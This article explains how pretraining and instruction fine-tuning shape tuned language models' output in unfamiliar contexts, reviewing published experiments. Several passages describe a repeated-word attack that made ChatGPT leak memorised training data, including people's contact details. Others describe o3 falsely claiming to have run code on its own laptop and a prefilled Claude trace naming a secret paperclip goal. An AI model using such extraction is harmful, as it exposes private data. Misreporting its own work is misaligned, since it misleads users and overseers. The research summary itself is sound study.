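# How pretraining and instruction fine-tuning shape what a language model writes in unfamiliar contexts

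## From web text to chat assistant: the two training stages and what counts as off-distribution

Large language models are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from them in two main stages. In pretraining, they train the network only to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, papers and computer code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document. In post-training, they train the same network further on a much smaller set of conversations in which an assistant responds to requests, and on feedback about its responses. The result is a tuned model, which is the one people chat with.

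Example conversations can't cover every input a fine-tuned model will receive. Some inputs lack the usual chat format, some concern topics absent from the examples, and some conversations develop in ways that no example did. In these cases, whether the model still responds as the assistant or continues the text as the pretrained model would depends on what each stage trained it to do.

### Predicting the next token

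Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At position $t$ the network takes the preceding text $x_{<t}$ and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 on the right token gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.00. Token losses add up over a text because token probabilities multiply. For example, three tokens predicted at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 have a joint probability of 0.1, and their losses (0.69, 0.22 and 1.39) sum to 2.30, which is $-\log 0.1$. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

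This loss rewards the network for matching the frequencies in the corpus, not for giving good answers. Suppose the line "What is the capital of France?" appears in many documents, followed by another quiz question 50% of the time, the answer 30% of the time, and a list of multiple-choice options 20% of the time. If we treat each continuation as a single token, a predictor that assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 1.03, which is the lowest possible. A predictor that puts 0.9 on the answer and 0.05 on each alternative would be far more useful to someone who wants the answer, but its average loss is 2.13, so pretraining pushes the network away from it.

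Changing the corpus mix, meaning the kinds of text in the data and the share of each, also changes the optimum. With more FAQ pages and fewer quiz sheets, the same training procedure yields a base model that tends to answer questions. Real contexts rarely recur word for word, so a network has to generalise from similar ones, and how it does so is much harder to work out than this toy example suggests.

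### What goes into the corpus

Most commercial developers publish little about their corpora. A well-documented recent exception comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that releases its models along with the training data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on this mix:

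| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers with LaTeX source | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The team built the web portion from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. They first used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. The team then used one classifier to sort these documents into 24 topics and another to rank them by quality, in 20 bands per topic.

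Ettinger and colleagues chose the proportions by training many tiny, 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitting a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and searching for the mixture with the best predicted score. The search increased the share of science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the best pages could appear up to seven times and the worst could be left out. The institute's earlier *OLMo* (2024) used much the same basic steps, putting its corpus through language, quality and content filters, deduplication, mixing and tokenization.

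A "model of web text" is therefore a model of a curated selection that includes scientific PDFs and leaves out spam. When a tuned model reverts toward its base, its output resembles that selection, not a random page of the internet.

### From continuation to conversation

A base model can already act as a crude assistant if the prompt makes helpful replies the most likely continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay arguing that post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, describes the traditional method. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's last turn. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this with a prompt that began with fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. This method steers the model only through the prompt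 and leaves its pretrained weights unchanged.

Instruction fine-tuning puts that behaviour into the weights. The training data are requests paired with the desired responses, and each pair sits inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The markers are often special tokens that occur nowhere in ordinary text. Developers then train with the same next-token loss as before, but usually count it on the response only:

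$$L = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{response}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The request still affects the prediction, as part of $x_{<t}$, but errors in predicting the request itself do not add to the loss. Fine-tuning with this loss therefore does not directly train the network to write a user's message, a web page, or anything else outside the assistant's turn. Its behaviour on such text can still change as a side effect, because the weights are shared.

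The quiz question above shows the difference (both outputs are invented for illustration). A base model that receives only "What is the capital of France?" might well write "What is the capital of Spain? What is the longest river in Italy?" and continue to the end of the quiz sheet. A tuned model that receives the question inside its template writes "The capital of France is Paris" and then a marker that ends its turn. Both models are working properly, since the base model's output is a good guess at the rest of a document. Such guesses can have some depth. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base model under Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished a story about a woman who asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and in the model's ending he writes her a lukewarm reference.

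Further training steps follow instruction fine-tuning. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first applied preference tuning, which raises the probability of the better of two responses relative to the worse one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes high-reward responses more likely. A program can check answers in mathematics or code, while another language model judges open-ended chat. Like instruction fine-tuning, these steps score only the assistant's replies to prompts.

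### How unequal the stages are

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues put the instruction fine-tuning of its Instruct version at 3.4 billion tokens, so pretraining used about 1,700 times as many. If 3.4 billion is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, the ratio is about 870, because training passed through that dataset twice.

However, the Instruct model started from a sibling model, not the base model. The team had already fine-tuned that sibling on 45.4 billion tokens of worked reasoning, and found that starting from it improved the result. Counting both rounds of fine-tuning gives 48.8 billion tokens and a ratio of about 120 to 1. A ratio quoted without saying which rounds it covers can therefore be off by more than a factor of ten.

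Numbers like these make it somewhat plausible that knowledge and ability come from pretraining while fine-tuning mainly selects a style and format, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. But token counts are a poor measure of influence. Fine-tuning used batches of 1 million tokens and pretraining used batches of 4 million, which gives about 3,400 weight updates for fine-tuning and 1.5 million for pretraining, a ratio of about 1 to 440. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $8 \times 10^{-5}$ in the Instruct fine-tuning, below the pretraining peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ but well above the $3 \times 10^{-5}$ at which pretraining was due to end. Fine-tuning also comes last, and its examples all shift the model in a similar direction. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the base model survives.

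### How the boundary between the stages blurred

The two-stage picture was once accurate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) only on a text corpus, and people got it to do tasks by writing prompts that the desired output would naturally continue, often with a few worked examples at the start. In 2021 Google researchers rewrote existing language-processing datasets as natural-language instructions and fine-tuned a model on them, which they called FLAN. The fine-tuned model did better on types of task left out of the fine-tuning data. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had contractors write example responses and rank the model's outputs, and used reinforcement learning to train the model toward the outputs the contractors preferred. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much the same method in dialogue form.

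By 2025, developers commonly added a stage between the two, called midtraining, in which the model still trains on next-token prediction but on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the institute's previous model family, which already had a special late-stage mix and ended its post-training with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Olmo 3's midtraining mix holds about 100 billion tokens. The rows that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic, meaning that a program or another language model generated or rewrote the text, add up to about 57 billion, more than half. These include roughly 14 billion tokens of question-and-answer pairs, 8 billion of step-by-step reasoning, and 6.1 billion of instruction data.

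The "base" model trains on 6.1 billion tokens of requests and responses before instruction fine-tuning begins, more than the 3.4 billion in the Instruct fine-tuning itself. Five billion of them come from FLAN, which counted as fine-tuning data in 2021 but is now part of the base model's training. The last stage before post-training lengthens the context the model can handle, and two thirds of it reuses the midtraining mix, including these requests and responses.

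The team included the instruction and reasoning data to improve performance. In a trial at full midtraining scale, a model trained on a mix with this data scored 50.7 on the team's average of base-model tests, compared with 48.8 for a model trained on a mix of equal size without it. Alibaba's 2024 report on its Qwen2 models also describes mixing instruction data into pretraining, and Marks and colleagues mention that Anthropic has used a midtraining phase to train on generated stories about AI systems that behave well.

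Chat text also gets in by less deliberate routes. The Olmo 3 web crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and by then people had posted many chatbot transcripts online. Nobody seems to have counted how many survived the filters. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a quality classifier to tell good pages from ordinary ones, and most of the collections used as good examples, including UltraChat and WildChat, consist of instructions or conversations with chatbots. A web page therefore ranks higher if its wording resembles a chatbot exchange, and high-ranking pages can appear several times in the corpus. So the first stage slightly favors assistant-like text, even though it held back deliberate instruction data.

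After a test, the Olmo 3 team left the markers, and no other part of the chat format, out of midtraining. When the midtraining conversations included these special tokens, the resulting base models also produced them in their answers. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The team chose to separate messages with blank lines.

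This matters for any experiment that removes the chat template from a prompt to see whether the model reverts to base-model behavior. Olmo 3 learned the format of a request followed by a blank line during midtraining, so an assistant-like reply to such a prompt may not result from fine-tuning at all.

### Three ways for a context to be unfamiliar

A context is off-distribution when it is unlike those in the fine-tuning data. It can differ in its format, its content, or how the text has developed, or in more than one of these.

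The clearest examples of off-distribution input are prompts in an unfamiliar format, such as the first half of a LaTeX paragraph given to a fine-tuned model without a chat template. Pretraining included many such paragraphs, but fine-tuning never trained the model to continue one outside an assistant's reply.

A request has unfamiliar content when it uses the usual template but differs from the requests in the fine-tuning dataset. Of the 2.15 million prompts in the Olmo 3 Instruct fine-tuning set, about 22% are logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning problems, 15% concern code, 13% mathematics and 11% the use of software tools, while 14% come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A prompt containing forty pages of an eighteenth-century ship's log and no question is quite different from all of these.

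It also matters whether the content was unfamiliar in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English web pages for pretraining and removed post-training responses with more than a small share of Chinese characters, so a conversation in Chinese is far from the training data in both stages. A model can hardly fall back on a base behaviour that was never well trained, so experiments on such inputs provide little evidence of how much of the text predictor's behaviour persists after fine-tuning.

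The course of the text is the subtlest of these. Each message may look ordinary while the conversation as a whole is unlike any training example. For example, the assistant's earlier turns may contain insults, or the user may have sent the same word two hundred times. Marks and colleagues point to work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that some conversations, including emotional ones, could move a model's internal activity away from the region typical of the assistant, and that the model behaved less like the assistant when this happened.

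A long enough chat also leaves the fine-tuning distribution, even if every message in it is ordinary. The Olmo 3 base model handles contexts of 65,536 tokens, but instruction fine-tuning used sequences of at most 32,768. Beyond that length, the model has trained on long documents, mostly scientific PDFs with some synthetic exercises inserted, but not on conversations. Whether the assistant weakens there is a separate question.

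### Reversion, carry-over or a default answer

There are three competing predictions about what a tuned model does in contexts that fine-tuning never covered. The first is reversion, in which the model continues the text as its base model would. The second is carry-over, in which it still responds roughly as a good assistant should. The third is that it gives a default answer, a generic response learned in fine-tuning, such as an apology or a request for clarification, that has little to do with the input.

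| | Compared with the base model on the same context | When the context changes | When the fine-tuning data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Nearly the same output | Output changes as the base model's does | Output hardly changes |
| Carry-over | Different, and responsive to the content | Output follows the new content | Style and behaviour change |
| Default answer | Different, and generic | Output hardly changes | The stock response changes |

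In the quiz example, now without a template, the base model assigns a probability of 0.5 to another question, 0.3 to the answer and 0.2 to multiple-choice options. If the tuned model assigns nearly the same probabilities, it has reverted to the base model's behavior. The KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, would then be close to zero. If the tuned model instead assigns 0.9 to the answer and 0.05 to each alternative, its divergence from the base model is 0.80.

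A large divergence does not by itself establish carry-over, because a model that apologises to everything also diverges widely from its base model. To rule that out, the experimenter has to vary the input. If the model gives a server log or a stanza of verse the same apology it gave the quiz question, the apology was a default answer. The most convincing test of a default is to fine-tune again with a different stock response in the data and see whether the output on unfamiliar inputs changes to match.

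Chat text in base corpora spoils the simplest version of this comparison. If midtraining has already taught the base model to give the answer a probability of 0.9, reversion and carry-over predict the same output, so the experimenter can't use it to tell them apart. One remedy is to choose contexts on which the base model and the assistant clearly differ. Another is to compare the assistant with a checkpoint saved before midtraining, which open releases such as Olmo 3 make possible. However, midtraining raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, so a gap between the tuned model and the older checkpoint combines differences in ability and style.

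A single output can also fit both predictions at different points. A tuned model might answer the quiz question in the assistant's voice, fail to end its turn, and continue with the rest of the quiz sheet. The answer would count as carry-over and the continuation as reversion, and an experiment that scored only the opening words would miss the reversion.

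## What finished assistants write when the chat format or the conversation breaks down

### A request with no template around it

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic assistant released in February 2026, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. Instead of a poem, the model wrote the end of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file in which programmers combine code, text and results. It closed a quotation mark and several brackets, then gave the programming language, its version and the version of the file format.

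Marks and colleagues describe the request as a field in the notebook's metadata, but the order of the brackets also fits the request being the last line of the last code cell, with the metadata after it. Either way, the continuation is a sensible guess about what kind of document contains the request. On the web, a bare request for a poem is seldom followed directly by the poem, and such a request could easily appear in a program that sends it to a language model. The output names Python 3.12.7, which came out in October 2024, so it resembles fairly recent files.

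Of the three predictions, only reversion fits. Carry-over would have produced a poem, and a default answer would have been an apology or a question, but the model wrote a well-formed notebook ending. Marks and colleagues say that in their experience, tuned models' completions outside a dialogue look very similar to those of base models. They use this as evidence against the view that a tuned model has goals of its own and only plays the assistant in chats. Such goals should show once the chat format is gone, but the researchers typically see no more sign of them than in a base model.

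Small details of the prompt could matter a great deal. The cat request ended at its full stop, but a model with midtraining like Olmo 3's might well answer if a blank line followed. We can't tell from one notebook from one Claude model how other models respond to a bare request.

### A template that also looks like code

A tuned model can also revert to pretraining-style text when the chat template is in place. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a user message containing only "{prompt}", it replied with the rest of a Python script. The code closed a string, passed it to Anthropic's API with settings for length and randomness, and continued for many lines, some of which checked for new tasks.

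In Python, a name in curly brackets can mark a slot that the program fills in later. Anthropic's standard chat format labels the turns with the plain words "Human" and "Assistant", and a script that calls Claude may contain the same two labels with "{prompt}" between them. Marks and colleagues therefore think the reply continues such a script. The parameter names in the reply's code support this explanation, because they belong to Anthropic's older text-completion interface, which required programmers to write the two labels into the string themselves.

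A small calculation shows how one odd message can outweigh the template (the numbers are invented). Suppose the labels alone make a real conversation 999 times as probable as a script. Suppose also that one user in a million sends exactly "{prompt}", while half of all such scripts have it in that position. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{script} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{conversation} \mid \text{context})} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.5}{0.000001} \approx 500$$

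The network doesn't have to compute this sum explicitly. Next-token training rewards predictions that agree with it, and fine-tuning corrects those predictions only on messages that resemble the fine-tuning examples. A template made of special tokens should be less prone to this confusion.

### Writing the user's message

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models only the markers that open a user's turn, with no request after them. The models wrote a plausible user request and then a token that ended the turn. The team fed each request back to get a response, and collected 4 million pairs of requests and responses.

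The requests were varied and realistic. More than half of those from the larger, 70-billion-parameter model asked for information, and others asked for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. The strongest evidence of the data's quality is that when the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on these pairs alone, it beat models fine-tuned on earlier public datasets. On some tasks it came close to Meta's own Instruct model.

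None of the three predictions describes this text well. It is neither a generic default nor in the assistant's voice, and it can hardly be plain reversion, because pretraining gives the base model little basis for continuing special tokens. The tuned model seems to have learned that a certain kind of writing follows these markers, although its developers may never have trained it to produce that writing. Xu and colleagues note that their method works even when the developer leaves the user's turn out of the loss. They suggest that the model retains an implicit memory of the requests it saw, and leave the matter to later work.

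Another explanation is that fine-tuning only has to teach the network what the markers mean. To respond well, the network must process the text after the user marker as a request, and pretraining has already taught it what people's requests look like. If so, the fine-tuned model would write requests after the user marker using what it learned in pretraining. One could check this by giving the base model a plain-text label such as "User:" and comparing the requests it writes with those from the fine-tuned model.

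The models do not always keep the speakers separate. When Xu and colleagues extended the method to multi-turn conversations, the models occasionally failed to stay in the user's role, especially the 8-billion-parameter one, so the team added an instruction at the start of the conversation to counter this.

### Assistant behaviour outside the assistant's turn

The best-controlled evidence against full reversion also comes from the user's turn. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that proposes flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, and they cut the message off just before the result. In their printed example, heads means an easy probability problem about dice, and tails means a request for help harming a large number of people. Anthropic's earlier tests had found that the dice problem was among the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the harmful request among those it least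 prefers.

Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A coin flip would not favour the dice problem, and a user reporting the flip would have no reason to favour it either. To test whether the effect was systematic, the team paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and ran each pair twice, once with the preferred task on heads and once with it on tails, for 50 variants. They rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to one. The tuned model gave substantially more than half to the preferred outcome, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

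This design rules out most of the simpler explanations. The output follows the content when the sides are switched, so the bias isn't just a habit of writing "heads" or a default answer. Comparison with the base model shows that the bias doesn't come from pretraining alone. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the probabilities in the printed example are 98.9% and 1.1%. If the base model splits evenly on this example, the KL divergence between the two models on this single token is 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.69 against an even split.

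It is less clear what the tuned model has learned. Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training may have given the network its own preferences, which mirror the assistant's, or taught it to predict that events generally go the way the assistant would like. They also suggest that the assistant's traits may show up in everything the network writes, whoever is supposed to be speaking. All three would produce the same coin-flip results. A more mundane possibility is that users in the post-training data rarely go through with requests the assistant dislikes, so the tuned model gives that outcome a low probability. Pairs of harmless tasks, one that the assistant likes and one that it dislikes, would help test this explanation.

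Marks and colleagues report a related result from a prompt with no dialogue. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that would go on to give instructions for causing mass casualties, and it changed the subject every time. They say tuned models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of extremely harmful text, even outside the assistant's turns. This looks like carry-over, but the evidence is weaker than for the coin flip because they give no base-model result. If a developer had removed such material from the pretraining corpus, the base model might not continue the document either.

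Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the chat template alone determines whether a model behaves like an assistant. Neither the cat request nor the harmful document had any chat formatting, yet only the cat request drew a completion typical of a base model. A plausible reason is that developers train models heavily to refuse harmful requests, using many phrasings, whereas nothing in post-training discourages a model from finishing a notebook. If so, whether a behaviour carries over would depend on the behaviour as well as the format.

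### Repeating one word

A conversation can keep to the chat template and still be unlike any training example. The best-documented case is now an old one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that when ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo, repeated one word many times, it eventually stopped and wrote something unrelated. Much of what followed was nonsense, but some of it was text copied word for word from the web. The change was abrupt, unlike the gradual drift that Lu and colleagues measured in some emotional conversations.

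OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so the team built a substitute by merging four public web-scale datasets into 9 terabytes of text. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in the substitute. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code, abstracts of research papers and the contact details of dozens of people. The longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. The count is probably too low, because the substitute is incomplete. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, whereas the automatic check had found 70.

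When the same model was prompted with random snippets of text, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a memorised passage. The rate was about 150 times higher after divergence, the team's term for the model's departure from the repeated word. This higher rate was also about three times that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but does not chat. That gap may reflect the prompts as well as the models, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received random snippets and not a repetition task.

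In a further experiment, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced and gave the model each one without its last 50 tokens. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, although it had written every one before. The instruct model completed 75%. The two models probably had different fine-tuning data, so the team concluded that the passages came from pretraining. Chat training had made them hard to reach in normal use without removing them.

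The work later appeared in a peer-reviewed version, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. It puts the number of memorised passages at 27,171 and adds tests of other models:

| Model | Leaves the repetition | Memorised text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Frequently | 27,171 distinct passages |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% of 3,750 outputs | 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs, from 23 documents |
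| Pythia, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters | Yes, at differing rates | Under 0.05% of cases |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | Yes | Under 0.14% of cases |

All twelve open models the team tried strayed from the repetition task at least some of the time. The method did not extract training data from GPT-4. The 2025 paper also reports that the weakness in ChatGPT has been fixed, but that the general problem of models straying from such tasks remains.

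The Pythia and LLaMA models in the table also stop repeating, even though they are base models with no assistant training. This makes it hard to describe divergence simply as the assistant giving way to the base model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which summarises the ChatGPT work, reports that the model departs from its chat style almost every time, but that only a fraction of those departures contain training data. An explanation of why the model departs from its chat style therefore may not explain why it produces memorised text.

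In the later paper, Nasr and colleagues also fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 examples of plain text completion to test their recall of memorised text. The share of memorised tokens in GPT-3.5's output rose from 0.08% to 4.3%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it rose only from zero to 0.12%, while the share for its base model was 4.1%. So a little training can restore text completion, but how much of the base model's recall it restores varies greatly between models.

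### How repetition removes the influence of earlier text

Nasr and colleagues (2023) suspected that a long repetition affects a model much like the special token that separates documents in pretraining. Developers pack several documents into one training sequence, and the network learns to ignore everything before the separator. In LLaMA 7B, Nasr's team found that the internal vectors at repeated words grew similar to the vector at the token that begins a text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) worked out how this could happen in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*.

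Their account starts with attention, the operation by which a language model brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. At each position the network computes a score for every token so far, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' content. Now consider a prompt of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of one word. Let $A$ be an upper limit on the total unnormalised weight of the prompt, and let each copy have an unnormalised weight of at least $b$. Then

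$$\text{share of the prompt} \le \frac{A}{A + nb}$$

The scores can't grow without limit, so $A$ and $b$ stay fixed while $n$ grows, and the prompt's share of the attention falls toward zero. For example, suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and each gets ten times the weight of a copy. The prompt then gets 50% of the attention after 200 copies, 9% after 2,000 and 1% after 20,000.

This leaves an average over copies of the same word. Most current models use position only to compute the attention scores, not in the content they average, so at the first layer every copy contributes identical content and the average equals that content. A word alone at the start of a text receives the same content, because it can attend only to itself. The last of many copies therefore ends up in nearly the same internal state as a lone first word. Yona and colleagues prove that this holds through all the layers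 as the number of copies, $n$, goes to infinity, and they observed the convergence in Llama 2's first attention layer with 500 copies.

This resemblance matters because language models treat the first token in a special way. Later tokens give it far more attention than its content warrants, a pattern that researchers call an attention sink. It appears to act as a place for attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and it helps the model write fluently. Yona and colleagues traced how Llama 2 creates one:

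1. In the first attention layer, tokens mostly attend to tokens other than themselves. The first token cannot do this, so it attends to itself, and this leaves it in a distinctive state.
2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that state and add very large values to the token's internal vector.
3. Later layers give heavy attention to any token with such a large vector.

After enough repetition, the copies of the word enter the same distinctive state as a text's first token, activate the same neurons, and become attention sinks too. Later layers then attend to them as if they began a new text, and the instruction to repeat a word has little influence on what the model writes next.

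The evidence for the neurons' role is causal as well as correlational. When the researchers set the neurons' output to zero, the large vectors shrank at the first token and at the copies. They also wrote a patch that holds one such neuron at its ordinary value everywhere except the start of the text. In the examples they show, the patch prevents the departure. Across three models, it changed scores on five standard benchmarks by between −1.8 and +1.0 points. The number of copies needed to create a sink ranged from about 450 in a Llama 1 model to about 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

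A 2023 finding also supports the theory. When a single-token word was repeated, the instruct model's probability of continuing the repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 copies, but for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% even after several thousand. Repeating a longer word doesn't produce a run of identical tokens, so the simple averaging argument doesn't apply. However, nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that model's neurons to confirm the explanation.

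Several things remain unexplained. Some words never create a sink in Llama 2, no matter how often they are repeated, and the first layer's behaviour in step 1 was specific to that model. Most importantly, Yona and colleagues say they don't know how the sinks lead to leaked training data. Their main example of leakage, a paragraph on 3D printing from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, paraphrases a web page in the training corpus and would not have met the 50-token standard that Nasr and colleagues used.

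The departure itself looks like a fault in attention that base and tuned models share, and it would occur with any fine-tuning that left these neurons in place. Reversion may explain what the model writes afterwards. If the network is in the state it would have at the beginning of a text, the chat template has lost its influence along with the rest of the prompt. The model is then in much the same position as Opus 4.6 with its bare cat request, and reversion predicts web-like text. Marks and colleagues count this case as the assistant breaking down and the underlying model going back to plausible text, which is consistent with the attention account but doesn't replace it. It is still unclear why ChatGPT produced so much memorised text and the open models so little. Nasr and colleagues guess that OpenAI trained on the same data many times over, which is known to increase memorisation.

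### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, and some get stuck repeating the same passage until they reach the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured this in open models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

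Looping was most common at low temperature, where the model almost always picks its most probable token. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model. The version with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and the one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of responses on the hardest third compared with 13% on the easiest third.

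Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning rather than to the base model, although researchers have known since GPT-2 that text predictors repeat themselves. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does. In one of their examples, they took a student's text from just before its final loop and let the teacher continue. The teacher did not get stuck, so the loop must have depended on the student's weights and not on the text alone.

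They use a simple model to show how such errors produce loops. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step with probability 0.7 and restates something with probability 0.3. The student can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is the useful one, so at best it gives each a probability of $0.7/n$. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. With three possible steps, each gets only about 0.23, so a student that always takes the most probable option restates. It then faces the same choice and restates again. A higher temperature breaks the loop but doesn't correct the probabilities, and the students still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

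Once a loop has begun, attention helps sustain it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that large reasoning models attend mainly to the first tokens of the text and to the most recent ones. When repeated passages fill the recent text, attention to them rises abnormally, which makes another repetition more probable. ChatGPT did nearly the opposite when it suddenly departed from the text it was repeating. The difference may be that a looping passage contains many different tokens. The instruct model could repeat even words of two or three tokens thousands of times, so a looping passage need not collapse into the state of a lone first token. This explanation is an inference from two separate lines of work, and no experiment here tests it.

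Looping is poor evidence that an assistant has reverted to its base model's behavior. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several ordinary instruction-tuned models, and they cite earlier work that tied repetition to repeated text in the training data. Reasoning data include plenty of backtracking and rechecking, so the loops may come from post-training itself. The study compared student models with their teachers, but finding out what the base model contributes would require giving it the same half-finished reasoning.

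### Claims to a human body and belongings

Traces of the corpus also appear when the format is intact and the reply is on topic. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also collect stronger cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and blamed mistakes on how it had physically used the computer, saying for example that it had miscopied a number because the number wrapped onto a second line. A Claude model that ran a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

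The sugar answer is weak evidence. Popular science writers use "our ancestors" as a matter of style, and so might the people or models that wrote the fine-tuning examples. The laptop and the blazer are harder to explain this way, because a developer would have little reason to reward such claims. Marks and colleagues argue that when the network predicts what the assistant would write, it draws on people in the pretraining corpus who wrote in similar situations, and a person who checks a calculation or arranges a delivery has a computer and clothes. Another possible explanation for o3 is that reinforcement learning rewarded convincing accounts of having checked an answer, whether or not any checking took place.

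These cases don't fit the definition of reversion. A reverting model would continue the customer's message as a document, perhaps by writing another customer's complaint. The vending model kept serving the customer as an assistant and took from its training data only a detail about who fills such a role. Errors on slightly altered riddles may arise in a similar way, with the model giving the answer to the familiar version.

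The borrowed character can also be a machine. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what set it apart from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, stopping partway through a phrase about a secret goal. The model completed the phrase with "making paperclips", then gave the user an ordinary answer that did not mention paperclips. An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal. Because the inserted words strongly suggested a secret goal, the result is some evidence of where the model finds material to fill a gap, but very little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

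### Selected examples and missing baselines

People tend to publish striking model outputs, and these can be rare. Marks and colleagues print one continuation of the cat request, but a language model samples its output, so the same prompt could have produced notebooks nine times in ten or once in fifty, with poems or forum posts the rest of the time. Those two rates would support very different conclusions about reversion. The 44% figure for Gemini is more useful than any single transcript because we also learn from it that more than half of the outputs never left the repetition.

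Anthropic has not said whether Claude's post-training included bare documents or unfinished user messages, so it is also unclear how far these contexts were from that training. If it did include them, the refusal to continue a harmful document outside a dialogue might have been trained directly rather than carried over from dialogues.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a base model to compare with. Among the Claude examples of unusual continuations, only the coin flip includes the base model's results on the same inputs, and only Anthropic could have run that comparison. For the others, readers have to judge by eye whether an output looks like base-model text. Nasr and colleagues had the same difficulty with ChatGPT because OpenAI had not released the base model behind GPT-3.5. They used the instruct model instead, which had also been fine-tuned.

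## What theory predicts for contexts that fine-tuning never covered

### What the fine-tuning loss leaves open

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on a fixed set of examples, and that loss doesn't depend on what the model writes in any other context. Two networks that give the same probabilities to every response in the fine-tuning set have the same loss, even if one answers a bare request about a cat with a poem and the other continues the text as a notebook. A theory of what tuned models do in other contexts must therefore also consider the weights that fine-tuning started from and how a change made for one context affects the model's output in others.

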